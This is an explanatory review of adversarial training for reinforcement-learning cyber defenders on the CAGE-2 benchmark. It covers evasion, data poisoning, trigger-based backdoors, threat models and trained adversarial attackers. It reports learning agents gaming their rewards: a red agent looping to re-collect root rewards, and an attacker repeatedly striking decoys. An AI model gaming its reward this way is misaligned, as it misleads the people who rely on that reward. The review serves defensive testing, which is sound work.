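# Adversarial training of reinforcement-learning network defenders against evasion and poisoning

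## Network defenders trained by reinforcement learning and the attacks on them

Autonomous cyber defence is the part of computer security that builds software to respond to intrusions without waiting for a human operator, for example by cleaning or rebuilding an infected machine. Many of these programs learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error with only a numerical score to guide it. When a neural network makes the program's choices, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. The agents have colour names borrowed from military exercises. The blue agent is the automated defender, the red agent is the simulated attacker, and the green agent imitates ordinary users, whose harmless activity the defender should not disrupt.

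It is well documented that someone who can influence a neural network's inputs or training data can often change its outputs, and an intruder facing an automated defender has good reason to try. One remedy is adversarial training, in which the defender learns while under attack in the hope that it will perform tolerably against real attacks.

### The practice network

Much of the research uses the same small network, from the second challenge of the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE-2). The challenge runs in CybORG, a program for simulating networks under attack. The CAGE working group of TTCP, a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, opened it to outside researchers on 1 April 2022 (*Call for Submissions*, 2022). In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and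 Stadler (2024) counted more than thirty methods that researchers had tried on it.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, by the challenge's organisers (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), describes a factory network of thirteen machines in three subnets. The first holds five user workstations. The second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's machine. The third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs to keep running.

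Red starts every episode with root access (full administrator rights) on the workstation User0, and blue can never remove it from there. Meijer (2024), in *The Art of Digital Deception*, interprets this foothold as the result of a successful phishing email. To get from User0 to the operational server, red repeatedly discovers the machines on a subnet, probes one for running services, exploits a weak service to gain access, and escalates that access to root. On the operational server, it finishes with an action named Impact, which takes the service offline. Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, describe how each move corresponds to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' behaviour.

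Blue has 145 actions and takes one per step. Two need no target: Sleep does nothing, and Monitor scans broadly for suspicious connections. CybORG also runs Monitor automatically whenever blue does something else. The other 143 come from eleven actions that can each be applied to any of the thirteen machines. Analyse inspects a machine closely. Eight kinds of decoy set up a fake service that legitimate users never touch, so any contact with it reveals red. Remove deletes red's access if red has ordinary user rights, but fails if red has root. Restore returns the machine to a known good state whatever red's rights were, but interrupts the machine's work.

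### State, observation, reward, policy

Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary for this situation, which Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, apply to networks. The state is the complete condition of the network at one moment: which machines red has reached, with what rights, and where the decoys sit. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives two things back, a reward (one number) and an observation (what it learns about the network). A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action for each observation. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

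$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return over an episode, which in CAGE-2 lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps.

The blue agent never receives the state itself, a condition called partial observability. For each machine, CAGE-2 reports recent activity (none, a scan or an exploit) and red's apparent access (none, user, privileged or unknown). In Hammar and his co-authors' formal model of the scenario, the signal from a machine depends on red's last move, the number of legitimate clients using the network, and random noise. The defender's picture of the network can therefore be wrong even if nobody tampers with it.

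The reward at each step consists only of penalties:

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - b - 10\,m$$

Here h is the number of hosts on which red has root, and s is the number of servers on which it does. The term b is 1 if blue has just used Restore, and m is 1 if red has just used Impact. We subtract 1 from h so that blue is not penalized for User0. A perfect episode scores zero.

A defender trained on these weights loses as many points for one use of Restore as for leaving a workstation under red's control for ten steps or a server for one. A policy will therefore lose points steadily if it restores workstations at every alarm or delays restoring compromised servers. An attacker can push a defender towards the first mistake by triggering false alarms and towards the second by suppressing true ones.

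### A few steps of one episode

CAGE-2 comes with two scripted attackers, red agents that follow hand-written rules. B-line's script already contains the network's layout, and takes the shortest route to the operational server, fifteen actions if all goes well. Meander starts without a map and works through one subnet at a time, trying for root on every machine before it moves on. (A third script, Sleep, does nothing, and tests whether blue can leave a healthy network alone. Almost every submitted agent could.)

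Suppose B-line is the opponent. Within each step, blue moves first, then green, then red. In step 1, blue sets up a decoy web server on Enterprise0, and red scans the user subnet and finds four more workstations. In step 2, blue monitors while red probes User3 for services. In step 3, blue monitors again, and red exploits a service on User3 and gains user-level access. The reward so far is zero because only root access is penalized, but the observation now shows an exploit on User3.

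Step 4 matters more. If blue uses Remove on User3, red's attempt to escalate fails because it has no access left to escalate, the reward stays at zero, and B-line's script goes back to the exploit. If blue uses Analyse, red gains root on User3 and learns the address of an enterprise server. Blue then loses 0.1 at that step and every later one, and Remove no longer works on User3. If the server is Enterprise0, the decoy helps because red picks the highest-ranked exploit available three times out of four, the decoy outranks the server's one real weakness, and an exploit aimed at a decoy always fails.

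Suppose blue does nothing, every red action succeeds and no exploit gains root directly. Blue then loses 0.1 points per step from step 4, 1.1 from step 7, when red takes over the first enterprise server, 2.1 from step 11 and 3.1 at step 14. From step 15, red repeats Impact and blue loses 13.1 points per step. The total loss over 100 steps is about 1,141 points. The best submission lost between 11 and 12 points to the same attacker.

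### Learning methods and their scores

The algorithms that train these agents fall into two families. Value-based methods, such as DQN (deep Q-network), train a neural network to estimate the return from each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), adjust the action probabilities directly. PPO makes small, capped updates, while A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel to update one shared network.

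PPO dominated the submissions to CAGE-2. Kiely and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes with each combination of attacker and episode length. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the 100-step returns of five of their numbered agents.

| Agent | Method | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hierarchical PPO with hand-written rules | −14.01 to −13.51 | −16.84 to −16.35 |
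| 2 | Ensemble of PPO ensembles | −11.78 to −11.01 | −19.71 to −19.05 |
| 8 | Single PPO with transfer learning | −20.00 to −19.14 | −19.05 to −18.26 |
| 14 | Hierarchical PPO | −17.75 to −17.12 | −59.25 to −56.19 |
| 17 | Ensemble of value-based networks | −25.08 to −22.84 | −69.31 to −66.47 |

An ensemble takes a vote among several trained networks. A hierarchical agent has a selector that identifies which red agent is present and hands control to a policy trained against it. The hierarchical agents did best overall, but recognising one of two known scripts is much easier than coping with an intruder nobody has seen before. The organisers found that a single policy trained against one attacker did poorly against others. Agent 14 did more than three times worse against Meander than against B-line, even though the designers knew about both opponents in advance.

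All these scores come from a simulator, which represents a machine as a set of variables and an exploit as a change to one of them. An emulator runs virtual machines with real operating systems and software, so an exploit has to work against them. Simulators are fast, which matters because a learner may need millions of steps, but they contain errors. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that the original CAGE-2 code reliably gave the exploitation penalty for only some types of exploit, and that blue's observations sometimes missed an exploitation altogether. They published a repaired version and a stripped-down one, MiniCAGE, which runs up to 1,000 times faster in parallel and reproduced the original's scores almost exactly for six pairs of simple attackers and defenders. Scores from the original and the repaired code are not strictly comparable, and an agent trained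 on the original may have learned behavior that works only because of its bugs.

### Attacks on the agent itself

Everything red does in the episode above is part of an ordinary intrusion against machines, which blue's job is to stop. A second class of attack targets the blue agent itself, through either its observations or its training.

*Evasion* misleads a trained agent during use without changing the agent itself. The idea came from research on image classifiers, which found that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture could produce a wrong label. In a network, the attacker may not need to falsify anything. Meijer trained an attacking (red) agent against one fixed CAGE-2 defender, allowing the attacker only red's normal moves, and the defender became over 40% worse at protecting the operational server. Among other tricks, red learned to attack machines it had already compromised. The defender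 responded by restoring workstations while red already had privileged access in the other subnets.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, while the agent is learning. For example, a company might retrain its defender every month on stored records of past episodes. An intruder who can edit those records could delete the penalties that followed every break-in at Enterprise1. The next version of the agent would learn that losing Enterprise1 brings no penalty, and would stop defending it. Researchers have carried out attacks of this kind on simulated network defenders.

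A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the same company, the intruder might instead alter the retraining records so that blue earns a bonus for Sleep whenever someone scans three particular workstations in a set order. The retrained agent otherwise defends as well as before, so a routine test finds nothing wrong. An intruder who knows the sequence can perform the scans and then work undisturbed. A backdoor could also be planted before a defender is sold. Meijer raises the possibility that customers could buy a ready-trained defender and deploy it directly, in which case they might see none of the training.

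The line between an intrusion and an attack on the agent is less clear than these definitions suggest. Exploiting User3 to reach the enterprise subnet is an ordinary intrusion, but exploiting it again only to make blue waste a step is evasion, even though the log entries would look the same.

Conventional cyber attacks and attacks on the learning system need separate work, though, and by early 2023 the second had received almost none. In *Automated Cyber Defence*, Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) analysed more than forty publications against a list of requirements for agents fit for real networks. Fifteen of these described blue agents in purpose-built networks. Three of the fifteen trained the blue agent against an automated red one, and two supplied a wide variety of conventional cyber attacks. None included attacks on the learning system, which the review calls algorithmic attacks. The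 review ends with ten challenges, listing the hardening of blue agents against poisoning and evasion first and conventional attacks fifth. This order may not be a ranking, since the remark about descending importance may apply only to the requirements listed beside each challenge.

Vyas and colleagues feared that an attacker could take control of the blue agent and eventually of the whole network. They based this partly on attacks on learning systems in other domains, including botnet detection and automated portfolio management. The analogy is reasonable, but experiments are needed to show how much damage such attacks would do to a network defender.

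### Training for the worst case

In the usual set-up, the red agent is part of the environment, along with the machines and the users. Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, observe that simulators have come to use red agents with fixed strategies, and warn that simplistic or predictable ones produce brittle defenders. Training against fixed strategies finds the policy that does best on average against a known set of attackers. Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* that a standard decision process does not explicitly represent a second agent that receives observations and makes its own choices. A Markov game includes such agents as players, each with its own actions and reward.

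Adversarial training brings in that second player and assumes it will do its worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in N}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid \pi, \nu\,\right]$$

Here ν is one attacker strategy, and N is the set of all strategies the designer allows the attacker. The inner minimum is the lowest expected return that any attack in N can leave a given defender π with, and the outer maximum is taken over defenders to find the one for which that lowest return is highest. If the attacker falsifies observations, N contains every rule for replacing a true observation with a permitted false one. If the attacker is a red agent inside the network, N contains red policies. Poisoning does not quite fit this formula, because the attacker acts before there is a finished policy to attack. For poisoning, the minimum is taken over ways of corrupting the training data,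 and the learning procedure has to withstand them.

Exact solutions are infeasible to compute for all but small networks, so designers approximate the inner minimum by training an attacker or computing a damaging false observation, update the defender against the result, and repeat. The quality of this approximation limits the defender, because a weak training attacker finds a worst case that is too mild.

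With the CAGE-2 scores, if N contains only B-line and Meander, the criterion ranks Agent 1 above Agent 2. Agent 2 is the strongest of the five agents against B-line, but its worst case is about −19.4, against Meander. Agent 1 scores two or three points worse against B-line, but its worst case is about −16.6. The criterion also ranks the single-policy Agent 8, whose worst case is about −19.6, almost level with Agent 2, even though Agent 8 scores about eight points worse against B-line. This N excludes Meijer's trained attacker, false observations and doctored training records, so the ranking gives no guidance about them.

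## Deciding what the attacker can see and change

Adversarial training prepares a defender only for the attacks in the set N, so the designer has to choose those attacks before training starts. Security engineers record this choice in a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, which parts of the system they can reach, what they know about it and how much they can change.

If the threat model omits a move that real intruders can make, the defender first encounters it on a live network. Giving intruders powers that nobody has makes the defender perform worse in ordinary conditions to gain protection it does not need. For example, a CAGE-2 agent that has learned to treat every reading as unreliable will restore healthy machines or ignore true alarms.

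### Where an attack can enter

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted published attacks by whether they alter the state, the reward, the agent's actions or the model. Most alter the state, a category that includes the agent's observations, the environment and the training data. Counting these three separately gives six channels of attack, each with a counterpart on a computer network.

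The blue agent observes alerts, logs and traffic counts. An attacker who alters these in transit changes what the agent sees without changing the network itself. An attacker who works through the environment leaves the sensors alone and does something on the network, such as scanning a machine it has no interest in, so that accurate observations mislead the agent.

Rewards matter only while the agent is learning. A simulator computes them from the true state, which no intruder can reach. An agent that keeps learning on a live network has no access to the true state, so its rewards have to come from logs and service checks similar to those that supply its observations. An attacker who can falsify the observations can probably falsify the rewards too.

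Blue's actions are commands that a machine has to carry out. FARLAND, a framework that MITRE and the US National Security Agency built for training network defenders, lets an intruder replace any program on a captured host with a fake, so a clean-up command might report success and do nothing. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), who describe the framework, point out that an attacker could bias a defender by making its actions fail, though they did not test this.

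The attacker can reach the remaining channels, the stored training data and the finished model, before the agent is deployed, as in the poisoning and backdoor examples in the previous section.

### Knowledge and budget

A threat model needs to specify more than whether the attacker can read the defender's internals (white-box) or not (black-box). *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who sees only part of a network of 100 nodes and 172 links. The visible part has 34 nodes and 46 links in one version, and 51 nodes and 80 links in the other. The attacker trains a substitute defender on this part and uses it to work out which false readings would do the most harm to the real one. The attack generally did more damage with the larger view. A substitute trained with one algorithm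 also worked against a defender trained with another, so keeping the model secret is weak protection.

The number of attempts the attacker gets also matters. An attacker who can't see the model's internals can still learn a lot by playing thousands of practice games against it. An intruder on a live network rarely gets that many tries, but if the defender is a commercial product, the intruder may be able to buy a copy and practice on that.

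A budget limits how much the attacker may change. Han and colleagues allowed at most two false alarms and two hidden compromises per step, on a short list of nodes. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use four limits:

$$\|\delta_t\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \frac{|C|}{d} \le \kappa, \qquad \Delta_i(t) \le \Delta_{\max}, \qquad \frac{|D_{\text{poison}}|}{|D|} \le \rho$$

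The defender receives d streams of data, and the attacker controls a set C of them, at most a fraction κ. At step t, the attacker changes the data by δ, whose size is at most ε. The attacker can also delay a stream by Δ, up to a maximum. The system learns from historical records D, and ρ caps the amount of poisoned data relative to D.

CAGE-2 shows why ε and p must be chosen carefully. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes blue's observation there as 52 bits, four for each of the thirteen machines. Flipping a bit changes it by exactly 1, so if ε limits the largest single change (p = ∞), a value below 1 forbids every attack and a value of 1 or more permits all of them. With p = 1, ε limits the number of flipped bits, which is much closer to how Han and colleagues set their limit.

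The share κ should not stay constant either. In the unopposed B-line episode of the previous section, red had root on one machine at the start, two from step 4 and five from step 14. If red can falsify everything about the machines it holds, it controls 4 of the observation's 52 bits (8%) at the start and 20 (38%) from step 14. A fixed κ therefore lets red falsify too much early in the episode or too little late in it.

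### Falsified readings or ordinary actions

Han and colleagues let the attacker change node readings directly, without modelling how. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues cite that work as an example of an unrealistic assumption. They argue that a network defender's observations come from logs, databases and traffic records, and that cryptography can protect the integrity of all of these. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) argue similarly in *Network Defense is Not a Game* that falsifying observations directly means tampering with traffic and client logs, which encryption and other traditional measures can prevent. In their view, a realistic attacker misleads the defender through actions on the network or interferes with the defender's own actions.

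Encryption hides the content of a message in transit, and an authentication code, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key, exposes any change to it. With both in place, an intruder between a workstation and the central log server can do little. But neither checks whether the workstation's report is true, so an intruder who controls the workstation can encrypt and authenticate a false one.

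Designers of secure logging systems assume this limit. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) presents a logger that tags each record as the system writes it, then immediately overwrites the key with the next one. An intruder who later gains root cannot recover the old keys, and so cannot alter the record of the break-in without detection. But the intruder then controls the logger, so the guarantee does not cover anything it writes afterwards. In CAGE-2, such a logger would protect User3's record of the exploit in step 3, but not records written after red gains root in step 4. It would protect nothing on User0, where red has root from the beginning. Another limitation is that the logger serves an auditor who examines the logs later, whereas a blue agent has to act on them at once.

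Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their threat model. They assume that the attacker cannot break the cryptography but can use compromised machines to drop, delay, replay or fabricate readings. They also assume that at least one trustworthy data source always remains, which a designer should check against the actual network.

The encryption argument works when sensors sit outside the machines they watch, as in network equipment or beneath a virtual machine, because direct falsification is then hard. FARLAND's monitor, for example, can run at a lower level than the virtual machines it watches, so an intruder who captures one of them does not also capture the monitor. Many real defences, however, rely on software installed on the machines themselves.

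Intruders routinely attack that software. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, lists well over a hundred groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have interfered with security tools or can do so. Salt Typhoon, for instance, disabled logging and stopped logs from reaching the systems that collect them. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* reports that the security firm ESET tracked nearly 90 tools in active use for disabling endpoint detection and response (EDR), the sensor software that companies install on each machine. Attackers typically run these tools after gaining high privileges and just before encrypting the victim's files.

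Most of these cases involve silencing a sensor, which is cruder than making it report false data. A defender can notice when a sensor stops reporting, and MITRE recommends checking that every machine expected to report is doing so. This is difficult in CAGE-2, because its activity reading has a value for no activity but none for a missing report. In subtler cases, APT5 prevented certain log events from being written, and the Waterbear malware can hide processes and network connections from a security product while the product keeps running.

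This evidence supports only half of the attack that Han and colleagues studied. Their attacker hides compromises on nodes it already holds, where it could plausibly control the sensor. It also creates false alarms on nodes it does not hold, but capturing one machine gives it no obvious power to rewrite another's reports.

However, red can cause false alarms without rewriting anything, by scanning or attacking a healthy machine and letting the sensors report this accurately. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes a related point about cloud services, where whoever sends a request chooses some of the text in the log, such as file names and the name of the requesting program. An attacker can therefore write part of a genuine log.

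Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues also argue that someone able to tamper heavily with logs and traffic is too strong to need to fool the AI as a first step. That is persuasive for an intruder who controls the whole network. But an intruder with root on one workstation can falsify that workstation's reports while still several machines away from the operational server, and could reach the server by fooling the defender.

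Experiments confirm that ordinary actions are dangerous. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to plan attacks and used a second model to turn the plans into programs. The programs could use only the simulator's legal actions and could not look up hidden facts such as which machines were decoys. In simulation, these attacks worsened the returns of four defenders by 628% on average. The defenders were built for CAGE-4, a later challenge with several cooperating blue agents. Some of the damage came from better intrusion, including avoiding decoys, so the figure does not measure deception alone. Meijer's red agent, which re-attacked machines it already held, is a clearer case of misleading the defender.

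### The FARLAND deception experiment

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues illustrated their position on a network of ten machines. A red agent looked for a server holding a sensitive file and tried to steal the file. Blue could choose a machine and isolate it, move it to an existing decoy network or move it to a new one. For each machine, blue saw counts of events such as file copies, web requests, remote logins and reconnaissance, along with the failures the machine reported. Blue received a higher reward for trapping red in a decoy network than for isolating it, and was penalized for disturbing machines that were behaving normally. An episode ended when red stole the real file or a fake one, or after 100 steps.

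They trained blue with PPO, A3C and APEX-DQN (a form of DQN that collects experience from many copies of the environment in parallel) at several learning rates. Five million training steps came to about 120,000 episodes. An emulated game with ten machines took ten minutes on average, so the training almost certainly ran in simulation.

Red stole a file under all three algorithms, but in the better runs the file was fake. APEX-DQN with a learning rate of 0.0001 learned to let red steal the fake file from a decoy network, and its average reward approached 1. PPO with a learning rate of 0.01 let red steal the real file most of the time.

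Next, red mixed its theft with actions resembling those of ordinary users, which in FARLAND include sending files from one machine to another. Blue trained against this red agent using APEX-DQN with the same settings as before. Red now stole the real file in most episodes, and blue never learned a suitable policy.

The plots show that harmless-looking behaviour by the attacker can spoil training for one algorithm on one small network. They are training curves, so they are evidence about poisoning. A test of evasion would require exposing the successful agent to the deceptive attacker after its learning had stopped, and no experiment did this. PPO and A3C were never run against the deceptive attacker.

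The cause of the failure is also uncertain. PPO had already failed at one learning rate without any deception, so a setting that suited the plain attacker may have been wrong for the deceptive one. There was also no comparison with a defender that does not learn, such as a set of hand-written rules. An attacker who behaves like an employee is harder for any defender to spot, so some of the loss may reflect the harder problem rather than a weakness of reinforcement learning.

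Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues also outline a stronger attacker. It first computes a target observation ô, the one that would push blue's policy furthest in the attacker's favour. It then estimates p(x | ô), the probability of each possible sequence of events x given that the sensors report ô, and performs the actions most likely to produce that report. The second stage distinguishes an indirect attacker from a direct one, since some observations that a direct attacker could falsify may be impossible to cause by acting on the network. They left a full study of this method to later work.

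### A range of networks

Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley argue more broadly that network defence is a collection of games whose rules are uncertain and may change over time. They propose defining the task as a probability distribution over environments, each with its own layout, user behaviour, service requirements, attacker techniques and list of blue actions. A generative program specifies this distribution, making some choices at random with set probabilities, so each run can produce a different episode. Designers can fit those probabilities to real logs. The range of environments must be limited, because blue cannot learn or be evaluated against completely arbitrary attackers.

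With P for the distribution and G(π, e) for the return of policy π in environment e, the natural training goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{e \sim P}\left[\,G(\pi, e)\,\right]$$

This is an average, so it can hide rare disasters. If one environment in a hundred contains a deceptive attacker who lowers blue's score by 1,000 points, the average falls by only 10 points, and training may well leave the weakness in place. A real attacker who discovers it will use it every time. It makes sense to average over layouts and users, which nobody chooses in order to hurt blue, and to take the worst case over the attacker's choices.

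CAGE-2 offers very little variety, with one network layout and two active attacker scripts, B-line and Meander. An easy addition is RedSwitch, which Samaddar and colleagues credit to Potteiger and colleagues. It begins as Meander and changes to B-line after a random number of steps. A hierarchical defender that identifies its opponent only once, early in the episode, would run the wrong policy after the switch.

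### A threat model for the thirteen machines

For the CAGE-2 network, suppose red wants to take the operational server offline, starts with root on User0, knows the layout as B-line does, and cannot read the blue agent's internals. Blue runs on its own isolated machine that red cannot capture. Network equipment supplies the two bits of the activity reading, and software on each machine supplies the two bits of the access reading. Tests should run on the repaired simulator of Emerson and colleagues, so that testers do not mistake the original's bugs for the effects of an attack.

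| Channel | Plausible? | Why | Training it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red's ordinary actions | Yes | They need no extra access, though each deceptive move costs red a step | Red agents that learn, with varied user behaviour |
| Access readings from machines where red has root | Yes, mostly to hide red | Red controls the sensor: 2 bits of 52 at the start, 10 by step 14 if B-line meets no resistance | Falsified observations, limited to those machines |
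| Activity readings, and access readings from other machines | Unlikely | The sensors are out of red's reach, and authentication exposes changes in transit | None at first, but worth a stress test afterwards |
| Blue's actions | In part | Red can fake the result of Analyse on a machine it controls, but would find it harder to block a Restore run from outside | Episodes in which actions fail without warning |
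| Rewards | Only if blue learns on the live network | The simulator uses the true state, while a live system relies on logs | Learning methods that tolerate corrupted rewards |
| Stored training data | Yes, if the company retrains on its own records | The records include reports from captured machines | Screening of records, and learning methods that tolerate some corruption |
| Delivered model | Yes, if the company buys it ready-trained | The buyer may see none of the training | Checks for backdoors before use, since training against evasion does not target them |

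## Testing a defender with attackers that adapt

A red agent that uses only its ordinary actions needs no access to blue's sensors, code or training data. Any intruder can take those actions, so designers should test what such an attacker can do to their defender before they harden it, and repeat the test afterwards. The test needs an attacker that learns by playing against this particular blue agent, because B-line and Meander follow fixed rules and do not search for blue's weak points.

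### Freezing blue and training red

The tester first freezes blue, so its neural network stops changing, and records its scores against the scripts and with no attack. A new red agent then trains by reinforcement learning against the frozen blue, earning reward for capturing machines and taking the operational server offline. When red stops improving, the tester freezes it too and plays the two against each other in new episodes. The main result is the gap between blue's score in these episodes and its scores against the scripts.

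Freezing blue makes red's problem much easier. If both agents learn at once, each faces an opponent that keeps changing. If blue is fixed, its choices are just another part of how the network behaves:

$$T_\pi(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid o)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

Here T is the probability that the network moves from state s to state s′ when red takes action a and blue takes action b. Blue chooses b from its observation o, according to its policy π. The left-hand side is the same probability averaged over blue's choice of b, and red can learn to exploit blue's policy by trial and error without reading π. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this reduction in *Adversarial Policies* and argued that it is realistic because engineers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then leave it unchanged.

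Write G(π, ν) for blue's expected return against a red policy ν, and ν̂ for the red agent that comes out of training. Then

$$\min_{\nu} G(\pi, \nu) \;\le\; G(\pi, \hat\nu)$$

The worst possible attacker does at least as much damage as the trained one. A bad score therefore proves that blue has a weakness, but blue may also score well only because red trained badly. In game theory terms, the trained attacker gives a lower bound on blue's exploitability, which is how much a policy loses when its opponent switches to a best response.

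### Adversarial policies in robot games and Go

An adversarial policy is trained to defeat one particular opponent through its own legal actions. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had already trained against many versions of its opponent, and an ordinary blocker beat it in 47% of games. A blocker trained as an adversarial policy beat it in 86%, without ever standing up. It fell over and lay in contorted positions, and the runner, which could see those positions, stumbled.

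The adversaries trained for 20 million steps each, less than 3% of the 680 million or more that their victims had received. The adversaries were not generally good players. The adversarial blocker won by affecting what the runner saw, which the experimenters showed by replacing the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical value. This blindfolded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the adversarial one 99% of the time.

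Strange behaviour alone did not explain the attacks' success, since a blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. Not every attack succeeded. In a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses immediately, two of the three adversaries did worse than the best ordinary opponents.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The first adversary, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against a version that did not look ahead. It tricked KataGo into ending the game early, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary.

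The experimenters then added a hand-written rule that prevented this mistake and repeated the attack. The second adversary learned to lure KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against KataGo at a setting well above the best human players. Amateurs could still beat the adversaries. When an attacker beats a strong player but loses to weak ones, that is good evidence that it exploits a specific flaw.

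KataGo's developer later added positions from adversarial games to its training data. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new adversary still won 56% of games against the updated program, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Gleave and colleagues had seen something similar with robots. Further training against an adversary cut that adversary's win rate to around 10%, but a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the old one had. A tester therefore learns very little about a hardened network defender by replaying the old red agent, and has to train a new one from scratch.

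### Meijer's attacker on the CAGE-2 network

Network defence is messier than Go and the robot games. Both sides in Go have the same moves and goals, while a red agent on a network has to discover a long chain of actions that is invalid in most orders. In a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Meijer tested whether the method would still work on the CAGE-2 network.

The blue agent trained with PPO for 4 million steps against both scripts, with green users active. Meijer raised the penalty for Restore from 1 point to 5, because an earlier version of the agent had chosen Restore nearly half the time, even where red lacked root access. The finished agent would have placed around twelfth in the original challenge.

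Red could not learn from scratch against this opponent, because blue countered its moves before red had learned which ones were valid. Meijer therefore first trained red against a defender that only monitors. Red first took the operational server offline after 100,000 to 200,000 training steps, and after 600,000 it did so reliably within 25 steps. Against the real blue agent, it never got out of the user subnet, probably because it had not encountered decoys before. Meijer then trained it for another 2 million steps against the frozen blue agent.

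The evaluation ran 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each attacker, with both sides frozen.

| Red agent | Blue's average return | Episodes in which red gained root on the operational server | Episodes in which blue kept the server online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

Blue looks close to perfect in the first three rows, but the trained attacker got root on the operational server in almost every episode and took it offline in about four out of ten. Blue's win rate against this attacker fell from 59.4% to 49.4% when episodes lasted 150 steps instead of 100. The 59.4% therefore depends partly on the simulator's time limit, and real intruders rarely work to a deadline.

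Blue's remaining wins also look fragile. In roughly 590 episodes, red had root on the server but failed to take it offline. Meijer explains that this was mostly because blue restored the server in the same step in which red tried Impact. That works because blue moves before red within each step in CybORG. If red moved first, many of those restores would come too late.

Red's main tactic was to distract blue by re-attacking machines it had already captured, as mentioned in the first section. This works because blue has only one action per step. Red used it to keep an enterprise server for another step. Red also attacked the operational server from whichever enterprise machine it held, while the scripts always attack from the machine where they found the server's address.

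That second habit is ordinary good tradecraft and has nothing to do with misleading blue. Meijer identified the distraction by reading sample episodes, which show that it happened but not how much of the 92-to-96-point drop it caused. A blindfold test like that of Gleave and colleagues would help measure its effect. The tester could fix blue's readings for the user subnet at "no activity" once red has left it, and replay the same red agent. If blue then does better, the distraction contributed to the drop.

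The study uses one blue agent and one final red agent, in a simulator whose known faults Meijer had only partly fixed. It shows that a defender can hold off both scripted attackers almost perfectly and still be easy to beat. It is unknown whether the stronger CAGE-2 entries would fare better, and Meijer suggests testing them against the same attacker.

### Faults that can spoil the test

Learning agents pursue the reward they are given, which may differ from what the tester intended. Meijer's red agent at one stage fell into a loop: it exploited a machine and escalated to root, blue restored the machine, and red collected the reward for "new" root access again. To stop this, Meijer raised the reward for taking the operational server offline from 10 to 25 and added bonuses, which shrank with repetition, for scanning and exploiting that server.

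Meijer notes that this loop resembles a denial-of-service attack on one machine. A company that needs its workstations usable would want to know that an attacker can keep its defender busy this way, so a tester should save such a run before correcting the reward.

Testing against a learning attacker can also hide a defender's weakness. CyberWheel, a simulator whose attack steps follow the ATT&CK catalogue, normally rewards the attacker for striking a decoy and the defender for having fooled the attacker. Masukawa and colleagues found that a learning attacker under these rules attacked decoys repeatedly, and both sides' scores rose together. The attacker would have looked strong to anyone watching only its reward. The researchers added a penalty for touching decoys, after which the attacker's gains became the defender's losses. It is safer to judge the test by what happens to the defender.

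Simulator bugs are harder to spot, because scripted attackers may never trigger them. CybORG's designers built it for training blue, and Meijer found several faults on red's side:

- An exploit sometimes gives root directly. The simulator told red that it had root but did not record the fact internally, and then rejected red's next moves as invalid.
- When blue removed red from a machine or restored the machine, red's observation did not change, so red carried on as though it still had access.
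- Unusual actions that no script ever tries could crash the program.

The first two bugs handicap red, so they make blue look stronger than it is. Other bugs can make blue look weaker by letting red do something impossible on a real machine. A practical check is to replay a few dozen of red's successful episodes and ask whether a real intruder could have taken each step. It also helps to train red against a passive defender first, as Meijer did. If red cannot beat a defender that does nothing, its failure against a trained one is not evidence that the trained defender is strong.

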